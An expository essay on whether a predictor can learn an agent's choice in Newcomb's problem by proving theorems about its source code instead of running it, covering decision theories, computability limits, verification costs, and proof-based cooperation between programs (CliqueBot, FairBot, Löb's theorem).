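# Predicting an agent's output by proof about its source code without executing it

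## Programs, predictors and two questions about them

Anyone who has a program's source code can find out what it will output by running it or by proving a theorem about it, much as one can prove that every multiple of six is even without checking each multiple. For most purposes the choice between these methods is a matter of convenience, but it matters when the program is an *agent*, meaning a program whose output is a choice, and someone acts on the prediction before the agent has chosen. Decision theorists disagree about what such an agent should do, and part of their disagreement depends on how the predictor got the answer.

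The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a *predictor*, a system that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. It has left by the time the agent chooses, and nothing the agent does can change what is in the boxes. Nozick reported that people split almost evenly over what to do, with many thinking the other half silly. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert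 and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box.

Most of the literature treats the agent as a person, but here it is a deterministic program whose source code the predictor has. It uses no randomness, so it gives the same output on every run. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) expresses the situation in a few lines of code. A "world" program calls the agent once to fill the opaque box, calls it again to see which boxes it takes, and returns the money. Because both calls return the same value, one can prove "if the agent two-boxes, the payoff is $1,000" and "if the agent one-boxes, the payoff is $1,000,000" without reading the agent's code. The predictor still has to find out which output the agent will actually give, since these theorems only establish the payoff for each output.

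### Four ways to predict a program

Suppose the agent's code adds up the first million odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 and so on) and returns "one box" if the total is a perfect square and "two boxes" if it isn't. This rule is arbitrary, but it makes the methods easy to tell apart.

The obvious method is *simulation*, in which the predictor executes the agent's program, or a copy of it, and looks at the result. It performs a million additions, gets 1,000,000,000,000, finds that this is a square, and fills the box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that digital computers suit this method well, because the predictor can copy the agent's state, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and have a perfect prediction before the original has chosen.

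A predictor could instead write a *trace proof*, a formal proof with lines for every step of the execution. The total is 1 after one addition, 4 after two and 9 after three, and a million lines later the proof ends in the theorem that the program returns "one box". The program has not run in the usual sense, but writing the proof requires doing the same additions.

A *shortcut proof* proves the theorem without going through the program's steps. After one addition the total is 1, which is 1². If the total after k additions is k², the next odd number is 2k + 1, and adding it gives (k + 1)². So the total is a square after any number of additions, including a million, and the program returns "one box", assuming its test for squares works. A predictor that reasons this way never computes the later totals, and its proof would be no longer if the program added a billion numbers.

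Finally, the predictor may ignore what the code computes and rely on a trait that merely correlates with the choice. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor knows only the chooser's nationality. With a program, the trait might be the programmer's nationality or a surface feature of the code. On episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan recalled a tournament of programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. Filan doubted that this made sense on reflection, though he allowed that such simple tricks can be better than nothing when there is little time to compute. Correlations can also help to predict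 people's choices. Neal describes a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers in which a predictor gets 80% of choices right, perhaps from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores.

### Proof, soundness, consistency and the box

Trace proofs and shortcut proofs both need a *formal system*, which is a precise list of axioms plus rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Most of the work on programs that predict each other uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the whole numbers. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 in a few lines from the axioms x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Logicians can encode programs and their runs as whole numbers, so "this program returns 'one box'" can be written as a sentence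 of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

A formal system is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. If PA is sound and proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes.

*Consistency* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the system never prove both a sentence and its negation, such as "the agent one-boxes" and "the agent does not one-box". A consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged system is unsound because it proves that a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, and halts on finding one, will eventually halt, when in fact the program runs forever. For an agent that does halt, consistency is enough to rule out a proof of the wrong output, because PA can prove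 the true output by a trace proof, and a proof of any other output would contradict it.

The *box*, □, is used to write sentences in PA about PA's own proofs. □S is the sentence "S has a proof in PA", so □(the agent one-boxes) means that PA contains a proof that the agent one-boxes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that □S differs from the statement "PA proves S". That statement is made about PA from outside the system, whereas □S is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear in further proofs within PA. A proof-based predictor fills the opaque box if and only if □(the agent one-boxes). Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs that read each other's code can cooperate by applying a similar rule to each other.

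LaVictoire (2012), in *Decision Theories*, describes an "inference module" that deduces a program's output from its source code. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem (no program can tell, for every program, whether that program ever stops) imply that every such module will fail to predict the output of some programs, so a well-written one must sometimes answer "Unknown".

### Is the agent in there, and does its output matter?

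Two questions apply to any of these predictors. Does the predictor contain an *instance* of the agent, meaning a physical process that carries out the agent's computation? Does its prediction depend on what the agent outputs?

If the predictor relies on a correlated trait, the answer to both questions is no. A predictor that knows only the programmer's nationality does not add up any odd numbers, and its prediction would not change if someone rewrote the last line of the agent's code to return "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of correlation to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

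For simulation, the answer to both questions seems to be yes. The predictor runs the agent's entire computation and predicts whatever output it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but their outputs match because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It is harder to define than the calculator example suggests. Rewriting the agent's code is a reasonable rough test, but it shows only that the prediction depends on the code. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code, so it is impossible for the same code to have given a different output, and asking what the predictor would have done in that case is asking about an impossible situation.

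The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. For example, a predictor could run the agent's program to the end, discard the result and make its prediction by tossing a coin. It would contain an instance of the agent, but its prediction would not depend on the agent. A predictor that uses the shortcut proof seems to be the reverse case, because its prediction depends on the agent but it contains no instance of the agent. However, people dispute both of those claims.

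People disagree about whether predicting an agent requires creating another instance of it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson argued that predicting whether a given person will one-box is "you-complete". He thought a reliable predictor would need a simulation of the person detailed enough to be another copy. Participants in the forum thread *Omega lies* (Omega is a common name for the predictor) had much the same argument about programs. One held that a human can predict a program perfectly without executing it. Another replied that perfect prediction always means running a model on some hardware, even if only in the predictor's head, and that the model must match every component relevant to the decision. This reply looks weak for the odd-number agent, since the proof by induction skips nearly everything the program does. But that agent hardly deliberates,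 and it is less clear how much a proof could skip in a program that weighs its options.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow a prediction to depend on the agent through a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. A shortcut proof could count as notes on scratch paper. MacAskill doubts that a sharp line separates predictions that depend on the agent in this sense from "mere statistical regularities". If he is right, a proof that uses one general fact about the code and ignores the rest is a likely borderline case.

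### How three decision theories choose

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges a choice only by what it causes. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and either way two-boxing yields an extra $1,000, so a CDT agent two-boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent typically leaves with $1,000. But suppose the predictor runs a simulation and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that the copy also wants the original to get rich. One-boxing then loses $1,000 if the agent is the original, and gains $1,000,000 for the original if the agent is the copy, because the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. The average gain is $499,500, so CDT now favours one-boxing. For CDT, then, it matters whether the predictor contains an instance of the agent. Neal makes the argument for human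 beings and conscious simulations of them. He leaves open whether an artificial agent and its duplicate, running in identical environments, would be two conscious beings or one.

An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) makes the choice that would be the best news. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 given one-boxing and $11,000 given two-boxing, so an EDT agent one-boxes. The source of the accuracy doesn't matter, provided the agent doesn't already know the prediction or the trait it is based on. If the predictor guessed from nationality and was right 80% of the time, the expected payoffs would be $800,000 and $201,000, and any accuracy above 50.05% is enough to favor one-boxing with these payoffs. An EDT agent can therefore ignore both the instance and the dependence.

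Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares explain that when an FDT agent imagines its function giving a different output, it imagines every instance of the function changing together. Facing a predictor that models it accurately, the agent therefore imagines the prediction changing along with its choice. It gets the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes. If the predictor goes by nationality instead, the agent two-boxes, at least on the most natural reading of FDT. MacAskill considers this a flaw in the theory, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) defends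 a modified version of FDT and accepts two-boxing as correct in this case, because the agent's choice has no bearing on its nationality and it may as well take the extra $1,000. When a predictor uses a shortcut proof, FDT's recommendation is therefore determined by whether the prediction depends on the agent's output, even if the proof is right every time.

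## How a proof can settle a program's output without a run

If an agent eventually gives an output, PA contains a proof of that output, because anyone can turn a record of the run into a proof. Take an agent that adds the numbers from 1 to 3 and one-boxes if the total is even:

```
n = 3
total = 0
while n > 0:
    total = total + n
    n = n - 1
if total is even: return "one box"
else: return "two boxes"
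```

The state of the run at any moment consists of the values of n and total (plus the current place in the code, which can be left aside here). The code fixes the starting state, (3, 0). It also fixes a rule for each pass through the loop: if the state is (n, total) and n is above 0, the next state is (n − 1, total + n). The trace proof applies this rule until the loop ends:

1. The state at the start is (3, 0).
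2. 3 is above 0, 3 − 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the next state is (2, 3).
3. 2 is above 0, 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the next state is (1, 5).
4. 1 is above 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 5 + 1 = 6, so the next state is (0, 6).
5. n is 0, so the loop ends. 6 = 2 × 3, so the total is even and the program returns "one box".

Every line of the trace proof is arithmetic on particular numbers, and PA can prove any correct sum, product or comparison of particular numbers from its axioms. The same method works for every program that halts, since each step of a computer changes a finite state by a fixed rule. The language of PA refers directly only to numbers, so logicians use Gödel's coding to pack the whole list of states into one number. "The program returns 'one box'" then becomes "there is a number encoding a list of states that begins with the program's starting state, follows the rule at every step and ends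 in 'one box'". The trace proof produces that number and checks that it meets these conditions.

A program that never halts has no final state, so it has no trace proof of an output. PA can still prove that some such programs run forever (an empty loop, for example), but not all of them.

In principle, then, a predictor can find the output of any halting agent by going through all PA proofs in order of length until it reaches one that ends in "the agent one-boxes" or "the agent two-boxes". If PA is consistent, the answer is right. This search is impractical because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of 100 symbols, and a fully written-out proof about even the tiny agent above would be much longer than that. A predictor could write the trace proof directly instead, but it would have to do all of the agent's arithmetic (whether that amounts to running the agent is a separate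 dispute). Proof therefore offers something that execution doesn't only when it can skip some of that arithmetic.

### Two kinds of shortcut

If the loop starts from 10^12 instead of 3, the run takes 10^12 additions, about 17 minutes at a billion additions per second, and the trace proof has at least 10^12 lines.

The shortcut uses a loop invariant, a quantity that stays the same from one pass of the loop to the next. If n starts at N, then total + n(n + 1)/2 equals N(N + 1)/2 before and after each pass. This is true at the start, when total is 0 and n is N. Each pass adds n to the total and lowers n by one, which reduces n(n + 1)/2 by n, to n(n − 1)/2, so the two changes cancel. Since n falls by one each time, the loop must end, and when it does n is 0 and the total is N(N + 1)/2. For N = 10^12 that gives 500,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,001 = 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000, which is even,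 so the agent one-boxes. The proof has the same number of lines for any N, although a larger N takes more digits to write.

A predictor can prove what the agent will choose without working out the total on which the agent bases its choice. Adding an even number doesn't change whether the total is even or odd, while adding an odd number does. There are 500,000,000,000 odd numbers between 1 and 10^12, which is an even count. The total starts even and switches an even number of times, so it ends even.

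Both proofs assume that the program's numbers can grow without limit. On an ordinary computer, a 64-bit whole number can't go above about 1.8 × 10^19, and the total here is some 27,000 times larger, so the machine would drop multiples of 2^64 as it went along. The prediction still holds because 2^64 is even, so dropping multiples of it doesn't change whether the total is odd or even. If the agent had tested whether the total was divisible by three, the formula would no longer guarantee the machine's answer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that, in software verification, a checked proof only verifies its own model of the system and its own specification of what the system should do.

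A proof can also skip a program's hard work when that work doesn't affect the output. Suppose an agent searches for a prime factor ending in 7 of some 2,000-digit number by trying every candidate in turn, and returns "one box" whether or not it finds one. The search could take billions of years, but the proof is short. The list of candidates is finite, so the search must end, and the agent returns "one box" in either case. A predictor can prove this without learning anything about the number's factors. It does have to prove that the search ends, because an agent stuck in its search would never return anything.

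The same reasoning covers less artificial cases than an agent with two identical branches. Suppose an agent spends hours estimating the predictor's accuracy to twelve decimal places, and one-boxes if the estimate is above the break-even point of 50.05%. If a line near the end of the code forces every estimate into the range from 90% to 100%, a proof can use that line to show that the agent one-boxes, without reproducing the estimation. This is probably the most promising way to predict a program that really does weigh its options without repeating all its work. The proof only has to show that every possible result of the weighing leads to the same choice.

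### The argument over 5050

To predict an agent's output without running its algorithm, a predictor only has to prove that the algorithm gives the same output as a simpler one, and then run the simpler one. A forum user whose account no longer exists gave an example in a February 2012 comment on Solvent's *My summary of Eliezer's position on free will* (2012). If you tell someone to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and they start counting, you can use a completely different algorithm to know that they will arrive at 5050. The user was disagreeing with another commenter, kilobug, who had written that predicting the future from the past usually requires simulating what happens in between.

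A third user, asr, objected that no general procedure can get the result of an arbitrary algorithm faster than running it. The first critic replied that speed wasn't essential, because the point was that one can determine the output without running the algorithm. Then asr made the stronger claim that a predictor of an arbitrary algorithm needs states equivalent to the algorithm's own, so any substitute for running it would be "effectively isomorphic" to running it. When someone asked whether this had been proven, asr conceded that it was only "a strong intuition" and listed related results that do have proofs.

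The strong claim fails for particular programs. For example, nothing in the proof that counts odd numbers corresponds to the agent's running total. asr's remaining claims are that some programs have no shortcut and that no procedure can always find a shortcut when one exists. The proven results bear on these claims. asr also wrote that every problem has a set of asymptotically optimal algorithms, which is wrong. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every algorithm has a much faster alternative.

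The end of the exchange matters more for Newcomb's problem. kilobug accepted the sum as a simple case, but thought that an algorithm that matched everything a person would say, including what they say about consciousness, would be as conscious as the person. The deleted user replied that the predictor needs only one bit of output in one situation, and that a quick scan of the agent's code might be enough to get it. That much seems right. Matching an agent in every situation is far harder than finding out whether it takes one box today, and an argument that the first task requires a simulation doesn't show that the second does.

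### What no predictor can do

The oldest limit comes from the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing published the result that no program can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. The standard modern proof supposes that such a program, H, exists. Let D be a program that takes the code of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own code as input. D then loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would loop. When D is given its own code, it loops if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "loops". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

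Take any program T and write an agent that runs T and then returns "one box". The agent one-boxes if and only if T halts. A predictor that gave the right answer for every program, whether "one box", "two boxes" or "no output", would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Searching for proofs has the same limit. If Peano arithmetic (PA) correctly proved either "T halts" or "T never halts" for every T, a program could solve the halting problem by going through PA's proofs until it found one of the two. So if PA is sound, some programs run forever without PA proving that they do.

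*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the limit from halting to behaviour in general. It covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Cooperates with every opponent" is an example. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has this property, and let A be a program that does. For any program T, write a new program that runs T and then behaves like A. If T halts, the new program cooperates with everyone. If T doesn't halt, the new program never does anything, so it lacks the property. The checker would therefore reveal whether T halts, which is impossible. (For a property that an endless loop does have, the argument works the same way with a program that lacks it.)

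Matching a given simpler program's output on every input is also a property of this kind, so no general method can carry out the step that the deleted user proposed. No general method can find the fastest equivalent of a given program either, as asr argued. The argument, slightly tidied, is to take any program T and write a program that runs T and then prints 0. If T halts, the fastest equivalent program just prints 0 immediately. If T never halts, no equivalent program prints anything. Watching the optimised program for a moment would therefore show whether T halts.

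Rice's theorem doesn't apply to features of a program's text. Checking whether the code contains a certain string is easy, as in the tournament Filan described, but the string's presence doesn't guarantee anything about what the program will do.

These results depend on programs that may run forever, and an agent with a deadline always halts. Such an agent can still make a predictor fail by working out the prediction and doing the opposite. Suppose the agent's code includes the predictor's code and runs it on the agent's own source code (a standard construction lets a program refer to its full source). The agent then two-boxes if the prediction is "one box" and one-boxes if it is "two boxes", so any answer the predictor gives is wrong. If the predictor works by simulation, it simulates an agent that is simulating the predictor, and so on, and neither ever finishes.

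If the predictor searches for PA proofs, an agent can run the same search and do the opposite of what it proves. If the search found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would two-box. PA would then also contain a trace proof that it two-boxes, making PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the search finds nothing and the agent never chooses. If the search is instead limited to proofs of at most L symbols, and the agent one-boxes when it finds none, the agent always halts and PA has a trace proof that it one-boxes. Every such proof must be longer than L symbols, since otherwise the agent would have found one and two-boxed, so an agent can halt without there being a short proof of its output.

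This trick works only for an agent that has enough time to run the predictor's whole computation. A predictor with much more time than the agent can run the agent to the end, and people discussing Newcomb's problem usually assume the predictor has that advantage.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same trick to prove the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. It states, roughly, that with enough extra time, computers can solve problems that no algorithm can solve in the original time. This limits how quickly a general method can predict programs' outputs. Suppose a method could find the output of any program with a limit of t steps in about √t steps, so that a program with a limit of 10^12 steps would need only about a million. An agent with a limit of t steps could run this method on itself and still have time to do the opposite of the prediction, so no such method can exist. The theorem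 doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about which problems are hard.

However, the theorem is about methods that work for all programs, and it rules out almost no shortcuts for a single program. For any particular agent that halts, there is a one-line program that prints the right answer immediately. The difficulty is knowing which program that is, and a proof is one way to find out. The theorem also does little to show that proofs must be long. Checking every string of L bits takes about 2^L attempts, so if every run of t steps had a proof much shorter than log₂ t bits, searching through all short proofs would predict outputs faster than the theorem allows. For a run of 10^12 steps, log₂ t is about 40 bits, the length of a five-letter word, which is shorter than any proof people were hoping for.

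So the deleted user is right about the sum, and asr is right that there is no general procedure. Which point matters more for Newcomb's problem depends on which agents the predictor will meet. The impossibility proofs use agents built to defeat prediction, but an agent that stands to gain $1,000,000 if the predictor expects it to one-box benefits from having source code that makes its choice easy to prove.

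### What proofs about real code cost

The best-known large proof about a program is for seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). The proof, first completed in 2009, establishes that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of handwritten, machine-checked proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The group puts the whole project, including design and implementation, at about 25 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives 20 person-years for the verification, and about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert, a verified C compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

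A proof about one version of a program doesn't automatically cover another. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel, announced in August a proof that the kernel keeps applications from obtaining information without authorisation on AArch64, a family of 64-bit ARM processors. It had proved functional correctness on those processors in 2024 and another security property, integrity, in 2025.

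Language models have since greatly reduced the labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

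The proofs haven't become any shorter. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they come to 180 million lines. The Russian site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The ratio per line of C is usually higher, because a single line usually compiles to several instructions.

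A predictor couldn't learn which box an agent takes from a proof that the agent never crashes. Some other results in OpenNET come closer. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published specification. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python programs behave. But a predictor who knows that a program meets its specification still has to work out what the specification requires for the given input. For the agent that adds the whole numbers up to 10^12, the specification is the formula N(N + 1)/2, which takes far less work to evaluate than running the program. For zlib, working out by hand what the specification requires means compressing or decompressing the data, which is more or less what the program does.

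Proofs can also cover everything a program does on the machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an ordinary program on x86, the processor design in most PCs. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first such proof to be published. Because the proof is about the machine code, nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

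Verification is worth the effort because one proof covers every input, and there are far more possible inputs under 64 MB than anyone could test. The figures above don't show that proof is an efficient way to get a single output for one input, which is all a predictor in Newcomb's problem needs. For most software, a run would give that output in a fraction of a second. Proof becomes attractive if the run is very long, if the predictor wants to know what the agent would do in many situations, or if it has some reason not to run the agent.

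The best source for a direct comparison between proving and running is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 151 very small neural networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on how often each network is right across all 16.8 million possible inputs. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

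| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic: split the network into three parts and check a smaller set of inputs | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: also use how each part works | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The brute-force bound is exact because it comes from running the network on every input. The cubic proof relies on a theorem about networks of this design: if the network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs related to them. The proof checks the simple inputs and counts any input it can't show to be correct as an error. It uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof uses 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one. It draws on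 what the researchers had learned by studying the networks' internals, which is that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Its bound is much weaker, however. A predictor with only this proof would have no answer for nearly a third of inputs, even though the network gets almost all of them right.

Each of these proofs combines a general argument that a certain calculation always gives a valid lower bound with a trace of that calculation for the network at hand. In the brute-force proof, the calculation consists of running the network. The other proofs use a calculation that takes less computation but still uses the network's actual weights. Trace proofs and shortcut proofs are therefore two ends of a range. A realistic proof about a complicated agent would probably fall in between, carrying out some parts of the agent's computation in full and replacing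 others with an argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the approach as a general way to test explanations of how a network works, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was noise. Parts of a trained network have small effects with no describable pattern, and a proof that doesn't compute these effects exactly has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers approximated several of a network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a predictor trying to prove what a large neural network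 will do may find no proof much shorter than the run itself, even though no theorem rules out a shortcut.

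## How two programs can predict each other

A predictor can run an agent to the end if it has much more time than the agent. Two programs that try to predict each other can't each have more time than the other, and if each needs the other's output before it can produce its own, neither ever outputs anything. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this: giving the simulation a random chance of stopping, and replacing simulation with proof.

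The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma played once by two players. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a version in the podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Each player can either take $1 ("defect") or give the other player $3 ("cooperate"), and cares only about their own money. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A player always gets $1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer the $3 they would get if both cooperated.

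Now suppose the players submit programs to choose for them, and each program receives the other's source code as input. Defecting is no longer automatically better, because submitting a program that defects may lead the other program to defect as well. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* (a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz) if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program. Much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, each program must decide whether to hand over money based on a forecast. Barasz and colleagues describe the two problems as analogous.

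### CliqueBot: matching the source code

The simplest program that cooperates with itself checks whether its opponent's source code is identical to its own, then cooperates if it is and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, before Tennenholtz rediscovered it. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $3. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most $1, so the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

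CliqueBot defects even when the two programs differ only in irrelevant ways. One person might add a space, or write "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the codes match, cooperate, otherwise defect". The two versions follow the same rule, but they defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents, but then the programmer has to do all the predicting in advance. Players who can talk beforehand might agree on an exact text, but Oesterheld thinks this would be very difficult for people who write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

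Despite this weakness, Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare source code can support a wide range of bargains. His result, which game theorists call a *folk theorem*, covers every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others did their best to punish them. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure $1 by defecting. One possible bargain is therefore that the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time, which gives them $1.80 and $3.40 on average. The first player can't improve on this by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would respond by always defecting. Most later work looks for programs that can support such bargains without depending on how the opponent's code is written.

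### ε-grounded FairBot: simulation with a random stop

A program could respond to its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent, with the program's own source code as input, and copying the result. This works against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. It fails against a copy of itself because the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

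Oesterheld's solution in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is to let the program occasionally cooperate without looking at its opponent. This is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.05:

```
with probability ε: return "cooperate"
otherwise: return what the opponent returns against this program
```

When two of these programs meet, each call has a probability ε of stopping immediately. Let N be the average number of calls in the chain, counting the original program. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length, so N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. For ε = 0.05, the average is 20 calls, including the original program and 19 nested simulations. The chain is longer than 100 calls about 0.6% of the time, and the probability that it never ends is zero.

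The outcome is certain even though the length of the chain is random. The innermost call stops and returns "cooperate". The call that started it copies that answer, and each earlier call does the same until the original program cooperates too. Each player's program starts its own chain, with different random numbers and usually a different length, and both chains end in cooperation.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the ε-grounded FairBot, the random stop corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to checking the opponent's move in the previous round, though the earlier rounds are never actually played.

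If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent receives $3 whenever FairBot cooperates, plus $1 whenever the opponent itself defects, so its average income is 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. This increases with p as long as ε is below 2/3, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. For ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets $1.15 and one that always cooperates gets $3.

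The $1.15 is 15 cents more than DefectBot would get against another defector. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so it earns an average of 95 cents instead of $1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of calls. With ε = 0.01, the loss is one cent, but two such programs need an average of 100 calls each.

### FairBot: searching for a proof

FairBot, the proof-based counterpart, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues credit the main result about it to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because PA never proves that an opponent will cooperate when it won't. As defined, FairBot isn't quite a program, because its search would never end if there were no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues mostly treat it as an idealised agent whose action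 depends on whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for searches of limited length.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation PA can easily prove, and defects against DefectBot. Its behavior against another FairBot is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on. Mutual defection looks at least as plausible as mutual cooperation, because both programs would defect if neither proof existed.

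*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out mutual defection. It states that if PA proves □S → S ("if S has a proof in PA, then S"), then PA proves S.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes □S → S for every sentence S. But PA can't prove it for every S. If S is "0 = 1", then □S → S means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to PA being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent. Levine points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which S is a contradiction.

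Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □S → S, and add "S is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of S, because if there were one, S would be true. But if PA has no proof of S, then adding "S is false" can't lead to a contradiction, since deriving a contradiction from it would prove S. The enlarged system can also prove this, so it proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to this system just as it does to PA, so the system can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. It is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves S.

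To apply the theorem, take two FairBots that different people wrote in different ways. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. (This is how the two programs work.)
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. (This follows from line 1.)
3. If □(A and B), then □A and □B. (A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part.)
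4. If □(A and B), then A and B. (This combines lines 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.)

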